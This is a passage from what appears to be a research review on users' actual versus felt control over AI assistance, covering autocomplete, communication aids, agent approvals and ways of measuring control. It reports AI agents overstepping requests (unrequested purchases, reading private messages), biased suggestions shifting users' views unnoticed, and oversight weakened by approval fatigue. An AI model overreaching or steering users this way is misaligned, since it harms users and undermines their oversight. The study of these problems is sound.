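Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) ran two further experiments with 2,582 people in total (*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*). The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Participants' views again moved towards the AI's position, and most did not realise this. The suggestions shifted views more than reading similar arguments did, so the information in them can't explain the whole shift.

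The researchers also tried warning people about the bias, either before or after they wrote. Scientific American quotes team member Mor Naaman as saying that "nothing helped". Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports that about three-quarters of participants considered the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and that views shifted even among people who used none of them.

These results suggest that being able to reject suggestions doesn't fully protect writers' control. The text still depended on what the writer wanted to argue, since someone determined to defend the death penalty could have done so with either version of the assistant. But the assistant influenced what writers wanted to argue without their knowledge. Kong's concept of decision-level agency covers this kind of influence. The share of AI text in a document can't measure it, because a writer who rejects every suggestion has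 a share of zero but may still have been influenced by reading them.

We don't know how long the changes last, since the surveys came straight after the writing. The researchers built the bias in deliberately and used the same slant for everyone in a group. An ordinary assistant's bias may be weaker or less consistent, though far more people use one.

Suggestions can influence style in the same way. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) reviews experiments in which people wrote more positive reviews when predictive text leaned positive and more negative ones when it leaned negative. It also describes work by Padmakumar and He, who found that language models differed in how much they made people's essays alike, depending on how varied the suggestions were. In Zhang and colleagues' study, suggestions that weren't personalised often used stock phrases about leveraging expertise and aligning with a company's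 vision.

Writers are unlikely to notice this loss of variety, because each phrase seems reasonable on its own and the similarity appears only when someone compares many writers' texts. Personalisation may reduce the loss, but it could also make it harder for writers to recognise a slanted suggestion as somebody else's.

### Speaking through a language model

Draxler and colleagues note that predictive text began partly as an aid for people with motor or cognitive impairments, because selecting a word takes less effort than typing every letter. People who cannot speak may use it to hold a conversation. People typically speak at roughly 150 words a minute, while someone who types by looking at letters on a screen may manage fewer than 15.

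Language models can narrow this gap. In *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication for Eye Gaze Typing Users with ALS*, Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2024) tested a system that expands initials into phrases based on the conversation so far. For example, "cyotw" could stand for "can you open the window" or "can you order the wine". Two users with ALS typed 29–60% faster with the system than without it.

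The user can still spell out a phrase that the system doesn't offer, but this takes much longer than it did for the writers in the earlier studies. At 10 words a minute, a 12-word reply takes over a minute, while accepting a suggestion takes a few seconds. If the suggested reply is roughly right but too formal, or leaves out a joke, the user has to decide whether correcting it is worth keeping everyone waiting. An interface that gives a fast typist full control over the wording may therefore give this user much less control.

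In "The Less I Type, the Better", Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023) asked 12 people who use communication aids to try phrases generated by a language model. The participants appreciated the time and effort saved, but stressed that the phrases should reflect their own style and preferences. Personalisation may be especially valuable for these users, because other people know them largely through the words their aids produce. But a personalised system also relies more on what the user has said before, which makes it harder for them to say something out of character.

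Brain implants that decode speech use language models at an earlier stage. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024) worked with a man whose speech was very hard to understand because of ALS. When he tried to speak, electrodes recorded his brain activity, a decoder estimated the intended sounds, and language models turned them into words. The system eventually got 97.5% of words right with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. *A High-Performance Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) reported an error rate of about 24% for another participant with the same vocabulary size.

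Both teams measured accuracy by giving participants sentences to say and comparing the output with those sentences. The decoding software had no access to the sentences, so it could not have produced them without information from the participant's brain. Accurate output is therefore strong evidence that participants had actual control over the words. In ordinary conversation, only the speaker knows the intended sentence, so listeners depend on the speaker to report mistakes.

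A language model corrects errors by favouring likely sentences, so its errors tend to replace unusual remarks with ordinary ones. Suppose a man tries to say "I feel old". The brain signals make "old" three times as likely as "cold", but the language model assigns "I feel cold" ten times the probability of "I feel old". Combining the two gives odds of 10 to 3 in favour of "cold", or about 77%. The screen shows "I feel cold", and somebody fetches a blanket. The sentence makes sense, so nobody else has a reason to suspect a mistake, and the man may leave it uncorrected if correcting it takes a lot of effort.

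### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand or arm of a disabled person, often someone with autism who speaks little or not at all, while the person points to letters. The method began in Australia in the 1970s and spread to the United States around 1990. People thought to have severe intellectual disabilities appeared to write fluent sentences and even poetry. Some of the messages accused relatives of sexual abuse, which led to criminal investigations and separated families.

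To find out who was writing, researchers needed questions that the disabled person could answer and the facilitator couldn't. In *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*, Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) tested 12 people with their usual facilitators. They showed each person a picture of a familiar object and asked them to type its name. Sometimes the facilitator saw no picture. Other times both saw pictures, which could be the same or different, but neither could see the other's.

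Nobody correctly named a picture that the facilitator had not seen. When the person and the facilitator saw different pictures, the only ones correctly named were the facilitator's. If the person had seen a key and the facilitator a cup, the typed answer might be "cup" but never "key". Other controlled tests had similar results, and in 2018 the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association called facilitated communication a discredited technique that should not be used.

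Supporters objected that the tests made people anxious, or that people refused to cooperate because the tests implied distrust. Anxiety might explain a wrong or missing answer, but not how a person could type the name of a picture that only the facilitator had seen.

Most facilitators were sincere. In *Clever Hands*, Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003) asked students to sense another person's intended answers to yes-or-no questions through that person's fingers, and to press the keys for them. The other person was working with the researchers and could not hear the questions. The students still got easy questions right far more often than chance, and gave their partner part of the credit. They had supplied the answers themselves without fully feeling that they had. This is the reverse of the false positive errors Haggard describes.

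Speech implants can produce sentences that only the user has seen, so they have passed the kind of test that facilitated communication failed. A communication aid that writes whole replies from a few letters needs a similar test. Researchers could show the user something that is in neither the conversation nor the model's records, and check whether it appears in the text.

Asking users whether a message is theirs works only if they can answer without help from whatever helped write the message. In facilitated communication, the facilitator's hand also guided the answer to that question. A "yes" that a language model helped produce has the same weakness, so users need a separate way to reject a message, such as an eye movement that the model doesn't interpret.

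## Automation complacency and the record of systems in daily use

The option to reject a message, the approve button on an AI agent, and the stop control on a robot arm all give users formal authority over the result. Their actual control depends on whether they would notice and block something they did not want, and someone who has stopped looking would let it through.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if a person's approval of an agent's actions is a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy says. Suppose a user reads half of an agent's requests and recognises 60% of the mistakes in those. Even if the user rejects every mistake they notice, the veto stops only 30% of the mistakes.

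### Complacency, bias and being out of the loop

Suppose an agent drafts an email to a professor and gets a deadline wrong. A user who sends the draft unread, because the earlier ones were fine, shows automation complacency. A user who reads it, remembers a different date and trusts the agent instead of looking up the deadline shows automation bias. A user who is out of the loop has trouble understanding what the agent has done and taking over from it. They may spot the mistake only after the agent has also changed the calendar and told some classmates, and may not know what to undo.

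Research on all three began with aviation and similar work. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automated routine monitored the gauges for malfunctions. Participants also had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either about 88% or about 56%, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

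When the automation's reliability was constant, people caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about four-fifths when its reliability varied. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. People caught nearly all the failures when watching the gauges was their only task. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having other things to do, which is usually why people want assistance.

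In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants make navigation decisions with an expert system at one of five levels of automation, from none to full. When the system failed, people who had relied on it heavily took longer to decide for themselves. They had also understood the situation less well, which Endsley and Kiris attribute mainly to receiving decisions passively instead of working them out.

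Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation improved routine performance, but people coped worse when the automation failed. This harm was most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. Most systems that infer intent select actions, so these results give some reason to expect the same problem with them.

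### Approving what nobody asked for

Unlike the malfunctions in the flight simulation, which were clearly faults, an AI agent's unwanted action may look helpful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's requests and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

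One group decided whether to allow each action. For the second group, an AI model allowed eight of the necessary actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group began by setting a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Who decided | Average number of requests to the user | Unrequested actions approved when the user was asked | Unrequested actions carried out |
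|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 40% | 40% |
| An AI model, then the user | 10.0 | 46% | 46% |
| The user's rules, then the user | 10.9 | 67% | 60% |

Participants reported high control under all three designs, including the one that protected them least. Having participants write their own rules did not help much, because 114 of the 140 rules were "ask", which only postponed the decision. It is unclear why the rules group then approved so many requests. People who had chosen "never" did not see the requests they would probably have refused, which left more permissive people to answer them. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the rules group, so the comparison was not fully randomised.

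An approval was not necessarily a mistake. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task did not call for it, but at least 84% of people in each group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have wanted it. Participants' own preferences are a better guide to which approvals were mistakes. Before the task, they had said how they wanted the agent to handle some of the same actions, and in the first two groups the outcome matched about three-quarters of the time. The mismatches may include changes of mind as well as lapses of attention. The task also had no real consequences, and people who decided on every action spent an average of about eight seconds on each.

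### Knowing how the assistant works

Users might check more carefully if they understood the system. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Use to Oversight* with 48 people, who had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter. A program offered up to five continuations when they pressed Tab. The researchers had added a spelling or grammar mistake to two of every five. Half of the participants had watched a four-minute video on how to use the program, and the other half a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked.

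People who had seen the longer video accepted more of the faulty suggestions, about 3.3 per 300 words compared with 1.8, and their finished letters contained more errors. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the program may have led people to trust it too much.

The evidence that an explanation makes checking worse is weak. The comparison of accepted suggestions was exploratory, with no correction for multiple tests. Only 42% of the group that saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group, and once the researchers accounted for native language, the difference in accepted suggestions was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.073). The study better supports the conclusion that an explanation does not reliably improve checking.

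Both groups reported feeling highly in control, with no significant difference between them. Their ratings of ownership were almost identical, at 3.95 and 3.93 out of 5. In interviews, people said they felt in control because they could choose when to ask for suggestions, reject them and edit the text. These options gave them real influence, but users still have them after they stop checking suggestions carefully, so they might continue to feel in control.

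These participants were still checking. Mistakes appeared in 15% and 23% of the suggestions they accepted, compared with about 40% if they had accepted suggestions at random.

### Approvals in daily use

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

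Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

The 97% figure is weak evidence of how carefully people were reading. If only one command in 100 is unwanted, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of commands, and someone who approves everything without reading will approve 100%. Anthropic got better evidence by replacing one request per session with a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, as we would expect if people were becoming complacent.

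The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. Anthropic also published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands and missed six of the 143 that people caught.

However, the check can make the agent safer without giving the user more control. It mainly targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's working environment, so it may not stop the agent from making a harmless change that the user doesn't want.

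The rejected plans suggest that many users concentrate on the decisions they care about most. Someone who reads the plan closely and then approves the commands with little scrutiny keeps considerable control over what the agent sets out to do, but has much less if it departs from the plan.

### How users change with experience

Anthropic has also studied how oversight changes as people get used to Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* reports that interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns over the same range of experience, where a turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.

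Experienced users may therefore be watching the agent and interrupting it when needed instead of approving its actions in advance, which could preserve much of their control. But the interruption rates are per turn, and turns vary in how many actions they contain. If experienced users' turns contained twice as many actions as beginners' turns, their 9% rate would mean fewer interruptions per action than the beginners' 5%. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start, since those who found the agent unreliable had less reason to continue.

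At the time, Claude Code asked about each action by default, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that part of the change may come from users adjusting the product to suit a preference for more independence. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that users could not easily steer five of the 30 agents it examined between sending a request and getting the result, so a low rate of interruptions for those five would not show that users trusted them.

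Checking less can also be reasonable. Suppose it takes ten seconds to read a request and an hour to repair a mistake. Reading saves time only if it catches a mistake more than once in 360 requests. A user who knows mistakes are rarer than that has good reason to stop reading, although they still give up control over the rare mistake. If a mistake would delete a year of work, the same error rate would justify checking every time.

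Approval logs cannot separate these cases because they do not record what users wanted or what they believed about the risk. Users' trust is more likely to be justified if they check more when the task is riskier or the system becomes less reliable. The rejected plans may be a sign that users check more on riskier tasks, but the testers who approved dangerous commands did not respond to an obvious change in risk.

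### Signs of lost control in conversations

Conversations with a chatbot reveal more about what users wanted. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain both worked at Anthropic at the time of the study. The researchers looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows a user's values or what the user did next.

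Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The most common, the potential for false beliefs, occurred in 0.076%. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software development.

Delegated actions are the closest to assistance that acts for its user. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest and apparently sent Claude's messages word for word. This need not be a loss of control, since Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself. They found clearer evidence of lost control in about one in 5,600 conversations (0.018%), which showed signs that users had acted against their values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

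These users had read the messages and could have refused to send them, so they had actual control over whether the messages went out. But they lacked authorship, because the words did not come from them and, in hindsight, they did not regard the words as their own.

The true rate may be higher, because people who regret a message have little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. The estimates of severe potential are also uncertain. More than 95% of the AI ratings were within one level of a human's, but there were only four levels, so a moderate case rated as severe would still meet this standard. Because such events are so rare, a few of these errors could change the estimate considerably.

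Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Their ratings were well below average when they showed signs of regretting an action or value judgement, but above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Approval therefore fell when people recognised the problem, so training a system on such ratings would do little to prevent problems that users don't notice.

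Sharma and colleagues also found that disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. This could have happened without AI taking more control away from people. Users choose which conversations to rate, and more vulnerable people may have started giving ratings, or people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The increase also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics cannot explain all of it.

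### What users say they want

Surveys can capture regrets that users never express in a transcript. Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research centre at Elon University, surveyed 500 American users of language models. Of these, 33% had felt they were becoming too dependent on the models for answers, 23% said that relying on a model had led them to a significant mistake or bad decision, and 21% had felt manipulated.

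These figures count people instead of conversations, so they aren't directly comparable to the much lower rates per conversation. If one conversation in 5,600 leads to an action the user regrets, someone who has 1,000 independent conversations has about a 16% chance of at least one. The survey respondents also judged for themselves what counted as a mistake and whether the model was to blame.

Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Agency*, asked what people want from AI in the long term, rather than the immediate desires they often regret. Their two studies used a nationally representative sample of American users of generative AI. People mainly wanted help with completing tasks, finding information and learning, and they reported the most benefit in these areas. Social and emotional benefits were less common and less important to them.

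The second study separated control over the experience of using AI from control over outcomes, meaning gains in what people can do. Users who felt more able to shape a model's output felt more in control of the experience and reported greater gains. Iyer and colleagues conclude that designers should prioritize both kinds of control.

This is good evidence about what users value, but the gains were self-reported. People may feel in control because the results are good, as they did in several of the laboratory experiments, or generally confident people may give high ratings on both questions. Users who want to learn are a particularly hard case, because someone who accepts every answer may finish the task without acquiring the skill they wanted.

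People may also overestimate how well they understand the systems they use. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on a survey of 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all respondents. Yet daily users correctly judged 49% of 12 statements about AI on average, compared with 48% for all respondents. The online sample was not random, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole population.

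### Does low felt control cause poor monitoring?

Pagliari and colleagues propose that a reduced sense of agency helps to explain why operators monitor automated systems badly. They cite evidence that people pay more attention to events they control, and that brain responses to errors are weaker when the sense of agency is reduced. In one study they describe, drivers using cruise control took longer to brake in an emergency than drivers who controlled their own speed. If their proposal is right, making operators feel more in control should also make them safer.

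These findings show that felt control and monitoring often decline together, but not that one causes the other. Automation can lower felt control, as it did in Berberian and colleagues' flight simulator study, but it also gives people less to do and less practice. A driver on cruise control, for example, may brake late because their foot is resting away from the pedals.

Two results suggest that felt control is at most part of the explanation for complacency. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's study, people caught nearly all the failures when watching the gauges was their only task, although this gave them no more control over the automation. Yan's participants reported high control while approving many actions they had not requested, so feeling in control did not guarantee careful checking.

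A direct test of the idea would have to change how much control users feel while keeping the assistance and the task the same. Nakashima and Kumada's flashing circle slightly raised people's sense of having stopped it without giving them any influence over it. Researchers could add such a flash for half the participants, let the automatic brake fail without warning, and compare how quickly the two groups respond. A faster response with the flash would support Pagliari and colleagues' proposal, while a slower one would suggest that the illusion of control had made people complacent.

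## How to measure actual control alongside felt control

Two people can give the same rating of control even if only one of them could have stopped the system. Researchers therefore also need measures that do not depend on what users report. Several exist, but they can produce opposite results for the same system.

### The angle between the command and the movement

The easiest thing to record is how far a machine departs from what its user told it to do. Collier and colleagues calculate a disagreement angle:

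θ_d = arctan2(|a_output × a_user|, a_output · a_user)

As in the blending rule, a_user is the user's command and a_output is the arm's movement. The formula gives the angle between their directions, from 0° when the arm moves exactly in the direction the user pushes to 180° when it moves the opposite way. The software already has both commands, so it can calculate the angle continuously without interrupting the user. Collier and colleagues hope that robots could use it to monitor and maintain users' sense of agency.

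In their study, the average angle was larger for reaches that participants rated below the neutral midpoint for agency, and it shrank as ratings rose. But as with path length, α affects both the angle and the ratings, so the angle itself may not explain the ratings. Collier and colleagues base the measure on the comparator model and caution that it may capture only the feeling of agency. However, their evidence for it comes from a questionnaire, which normally measures the judgement of agency.

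The angle is a poor guide to actual control. Suppose the user wants cup A, which is 45° to the left of straight ahead, but a tremor pushes the joystick 45° to the right. With equally strong commands and α = 0.75, the arm heads about 27° to the left, a disagreement of 72° with the joystick. The angle is large because the software is doing what the user wants. If the software has already settled on cup A at α = 1 and the user pushes straight towards A, the angle is 0° even though the push made no difference. The angle measures how much the software overrides the user's hand, but not whether this helps the user get the right cup.

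### How much the outcome depends on the goal

A more direct measure is counterfactual influence, or how much the outcome changes when the user's goal changes:

influence = P(cup B arrives | user wants B) − P(cup B arrives | user wants A)

In the two-cup example, an arm that follows the 70%-accurate signal has an influence of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An arm that always fetches the likelier cup has an influence of 0, because cup B never arrives. A system that asks after every "B" signal, and reads the answer without error, has an influence of 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, but it has to ask on 34% of mornings.

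Channel capacity expresses a similar idea in bits. It is the most information that the outcome can carry about the user's wish, whatever mix of wishes the user has. An arm that obeyed perfectly would have a capacity of 1 bit, enough to settle one choice between two cups. For an arm that gets either wish wrong 30% of the time,

capacity = 1 + 0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.12 bits

| Rule | Right cup overall | Influence | Channel capacity | Information when the user wants A 90% of the time |
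|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 70% | 0.4 | 0.12 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Fetch the likelier cup | 90% | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Ask after a "B" signal | 97% | 0.7 | 0.50 bits | 0.28 bits |

The last column is lower than the capacity because someone who nearly always wants A has little to communicate. A low figure in that column may reflect a user's habit rather than an unresponsive arm, so influence and capacity are better measures for studying rare wishes.

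Influence and capacity can also differ sharply, because influence measures what users get if they act normally, while capacity measures what they could learn to do. An arm that always fetched the wrong cup would have an influence of −1 but a capacity of 1 bit, because a user who discovered the pattern could get either cup by asking for the other. The reversed cursor in the brain-computer interface experiment by Evans and colleagues was a noisy version of this.

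Psychologists who study illusions of control use the same subtraction, with an action in place of a goal. Msetfi, O'Sullivan and colleagues call it ΔP in *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* (2018). It is the probability of an outcome after an action minus its probability without the action. They prompted 106 students up to 40 times in a day to press a button on their phones, or not press it, and see whether pressing controlled a sound. The sound came 25% of the time for some students and 75% for others, whatever they did, so ΔP was 0. Students rated their control from −100 to +100, a scale that maps onto ΔP.

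Students without signs of depression overestimated their control, while the most depressed were more accurate. Students rated their control higher when told about a single constant alternative cause, such as the phone network, than when told about causes that changed through the day, although their actual control was zero in both cases. Studies of assistance could also put felt and actual control on matching scales. Comparing changes on the two scales would be safer than comparing levels, because a rating of 40 need not mean that someone believes their influence is 0.4.

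### How much the person adds

A person who decides with the help of a recommendation may add a lot to it or nothing. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measure the person's contribution as

contribution = H(X | Y) / H(X)

where X is the person's choice, Y is the system's recommendation and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is the share of uncertainty about the choice that remains once we know the recommendation. It is 0 if the recommendation always settles the choice and 1 if the two are unrelated.

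In one experiment, 60 students accepted or rejected factory items by judging the length of a rectangle, with a red or green light as advice. For half of the students, good and faulty items were hard to tell apart. When these students had an accurate aid, they contributed 46% to the decisions, although the best strategy would have had them contribute 12%. They also did worse than if they had always followed the light.

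A higher contribution score was therefore not better, and someone who clicked at random would have scored 100%. The measure captures how independent a person is of the system, not how well they can get what they want.

On average, students' ratings of their own contribution closely followed the measured one, which is encouraging for anyone who has only ratings. However, the ratings seemed to depend most on how good students thought the aid was. In this task, a better aid did leave students less to add, but the same cue could mislead someone using a robot arm, because a very capable arm may still go wherever its user wants.

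### Outcomes that the assistance rules out

Measuring influence requires researchers to know what users want. In *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, Aronson and Short (2024) avoided this by asking which movements users could produce, whatever their intentions. They analysed a version of Javdani and colleagues' method, which helps towards all the candidate goals at once. In this version, the user's commands affect only the software's estimate of the goal.

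The software picks the movement with the best expected value over the listed goals, so it never picks a movement if another would be better for every goal, even if the user has some other reason to want it. In open space, this confines the arm to the region enclosed by the goals. With two cups, that region is the straight line between them. If the arm starts elsewhere, the software drives it towards the line, and the user can change only the direction of approach. Once the arm is on the line, the user can stop it anywhere along it but cannot move it off, so a spoon to one side is out of reach.

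Aronson and Short compare this to controlling a car's speed only through cruise control. They suggest that such indirect control may explain why users were dissatisfied with a method that made them faster.

They also found that the longer a user has pursued one goal, the harder it is to switch to another. In the two-cup example, suppose the cups start out equally likely and the software treats each joystick reading as independent. Ten "A" signals then take ten "B" signals to cancel. Aronson and Short propose gradually discounting older evidence by multiplying the accumulated total by a number k below 1 at each step. With k = 0.8, four "B" signals in a row would be enough to turn the arm, however long the user had been heading for A. They have not tested this with users.

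Reachability reveals goals that no amount of skill or effort will achieve, which a study with only listed goals would miss. But it does not show who decides between the reachable outcomes. An arm that chose between cups A and B at random could still reach both, but the user would have no influence over which one it brought. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* and use empowerment instead.

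### Empowerment

Empowerment applies channel capacity to everything a person might do. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define it as the most information that a person's sequence of actions can carry about the state they end up in:

E(s) = max I(A; S | s)

Here s is the current situation, A is the sequence of actions, S is the resulting state, and I is the information that A and S share. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose their actions. If the result of every action were certain, empowerment would be the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person could bring about, which is 1 bit for two cups and 3 bits for eight objects.

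Engineers also reward assistants for increasing a person's empowerment, so the assistant does not need to guess the person's goal. Du and colleagues simulated a person trapped by blocks in the middle of a grid, with an assistant that could move the blocks. An assistant that inferred the goal from a list of two always succeeded when the list included the true goal, but only 55% of the time when it didn't. It failed by putting a block on the spot the person was trying to reach. The assistant rewarded for empowerment always succeeded, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 with the goal-inferring assistant when its list included the true goal.

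They then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with two copilots that could not see the landing site. One copilot was rewarded for a rough substitute for empowerment, based on how widely the craft's final positions varied in random simulated flights. This reward raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%. Participants' average agreement that they had sufficient control was 4.7 out of 7 with this copilot and 3.6 with the other, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions.

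When the researchers gave the empowerment reward too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing. A player has more options in the air than on the ground, but this player wanted to land. Empowerment counts the outcomes a person could bring about, whether or not they care about them.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) tries to solve this with effective empowerment, calculated from how people actually behave. It proves that raising effective empowerment guarantees a minimum level of average success, but the proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible outcomes. Someone who wants A nine times out of ten does not fit this assumption, and their rare wish for B adds little to the total, as in the last column of the table. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead bases its objective on the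 goals people might have. This is closer to what a measure of actual control needs, because B counts even on mornings when nobody wants it.

Yang and colleagues measure disempowerment as a person's effective empowerment with a reference assistant minus their effective empowerment with the trained one. They apply this to bystanders, who lost empowerment in 27–96% of the simulated environments when the assistant served somebody else. The same subtraction would work for users, but the result depends on the reference. The paralysed man who could not move a block without a copilot had more control with it than without it, but he might have had less than with a copilot that asked before grasping.

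### Testing what users can notice and correct

These measures describe the system and its user together, but they don't show why the user's influence is low. The user may not notice a wrong guess, or may notice it but be unable to correct it. Researchers can separate these cases by planting wrong guesses, much as testers of facilitated communication showed the typist and the facilitator different pictures.

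*Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* (Yon, Bunce and Press, 2020) came close to such a test. Forty-eight people drew circles in the air while watching a dot. The dot followed their hand on half of the trials and replayed a movement from an earlier trial on the rest. People said they had controlled the dot on 88% of the trials where they had, and on 36% of the trials where they had not.

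The researchers used both kinds of trial to distinguish the ability to detect control from a general readiness to claim it. People falsely claimed control more often when the replayed movement resembled their own, and adding a bias towards claiming control to the model did not improve its predictions of their answers. Yon and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to chance resemblances could be enough to produce illusions of control. If so, accurate intent inference should create such illusions easily, because it produces movements that resemble what the user meant to do. Yon and colleagues did not let people correct the dot, so their test covers noticing but not overriding.

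Researchers studying assistance could make the software pursue a wrong goal on a few trials and record whether the user objects, how quickly, and whether they still get what they wanted. The override success rate is the share of these trials in which the user does get what they wanted. It is more informative than the number of overrides, which, like an approval rate, doesn't show whether the user was watching.

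When an assistant suggests text, researchers can also measure how much of it people delete after accepting it. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop when the next step became hard to predict. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred it to an ordinary assistant. Participants deleted an average of 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion when using it, compared with 12.9 when using the ordinary assistant.

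But the new assistant's suggestions were only about half as long. If the accepted suggestions were of typical length, people deleted about 22% of the text from the new assistant and 16% from the other. Deletion counts therefore need a correction for length. They also miss unwanted text that the user never notices.

A separate test is to withdraw the help and see whether users can still manage without it. A drop in performance is not evidence of erosion on its own, since the help may have been doing something the user could never do. Researchers also need to test users without help at the start, and to include a comparison group that practises without help for the same length of time.

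### Holding the signal fixed

When a new version of an assistive system performs better, the assistance may have improved, or the decoder may have received a clearer signal. Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, proposes separating the two by running the same brain signals through the decoder alone, the decoder with automatic completion, and the decoder with completion that takes its own uncertainty into account.

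For example, the man tries to say "I feel old". If the decoder alone produces "old" and the decoder with a language model produces "cold" from the same recording, the language model changed the word. If he had to repeat the sentence for the second test, researchers could not rule out that he had spoken less clearly that time.

Nagarajan's paper is a proposal with no data. It suggests recording how often users override the system, asking whether they endorse the output as theirs, and varying the amount of help to find the point where more help improves performance but makes something else worse. Nagarajan is most concerned about systems that adapt to signs of short-term success, such as quick acceptance, and drift from what users want in the long run.

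When people control movement, a replay of their recorded signals is valid only until the new policy does something visibly different from what the user saw. If the arm turns the wrong way, a user would normally react, but the recording doesn't include that reaction. Replay therefore works better for a single choice or a short phrase than for a long reach.

### Combining the measures in one study

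A study could combine these methods using a joystick-controlled arm and several household objects. Before each trial, the participant would get a card that the software cannot read, naming an object to fetch for a small payment. The cards would be assigned at random, so that any difference in outcome comes from the goal. They would name the same common object on 80% of trials, a rare one on 10%, and one missing from the software's list of goals on the other 10%. On a few extra trials, participants would write down a goal of their own, to check whether assigned goals give misleading results.

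Researchers would randomly assign participants to three groups and give them all the same help with grasping:

- **Signal only:** the arm goes to whichever object the joystick signal indicates.
- **Habit:** the software learns what the participant usually wants and goes to the likeliest object.
- **Asking:** the software learns the same habits, but asks when the signal and the habit disagree.

Each person would stay in one group for eight sessions of 60 trials over a month, because habits formed with one kind of help could carry over to another. Each session would include three more trials with planted mistakes, which participants could correct with the joystick or a stop button. Everyone would consent beforehand to a study in which the arm is sometimes made to err. The first and last sessions would each end with a short test without the habit model and, for participants who can manage it,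 another without any help.

After half of the trials, including all those with rare goals, participants would rate from 0 to 100 how much control they had over which object arrived. They would also say whether the arm would have fetched a different object if they had wanted one. This second question is directly about actual control, so researchers could check the answers. Researchers would compare ratings only from trials that ended with the right object.

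Measuring authorship requires separate trials. Participants would privately record which object they have in mind, if any, before a screen suggests one. After choosing, they would say whose idea the choice was and whether it feels like theirs, then answer both questions again a week later. Their answers about whose idea it was could be checked against the private record.

In a writing version of the study, researchers could also use the measure by Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*. It is the share of the information in a text that comes from the person's input:

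human contribution = [I(y) − I(y | x)] / I(y)

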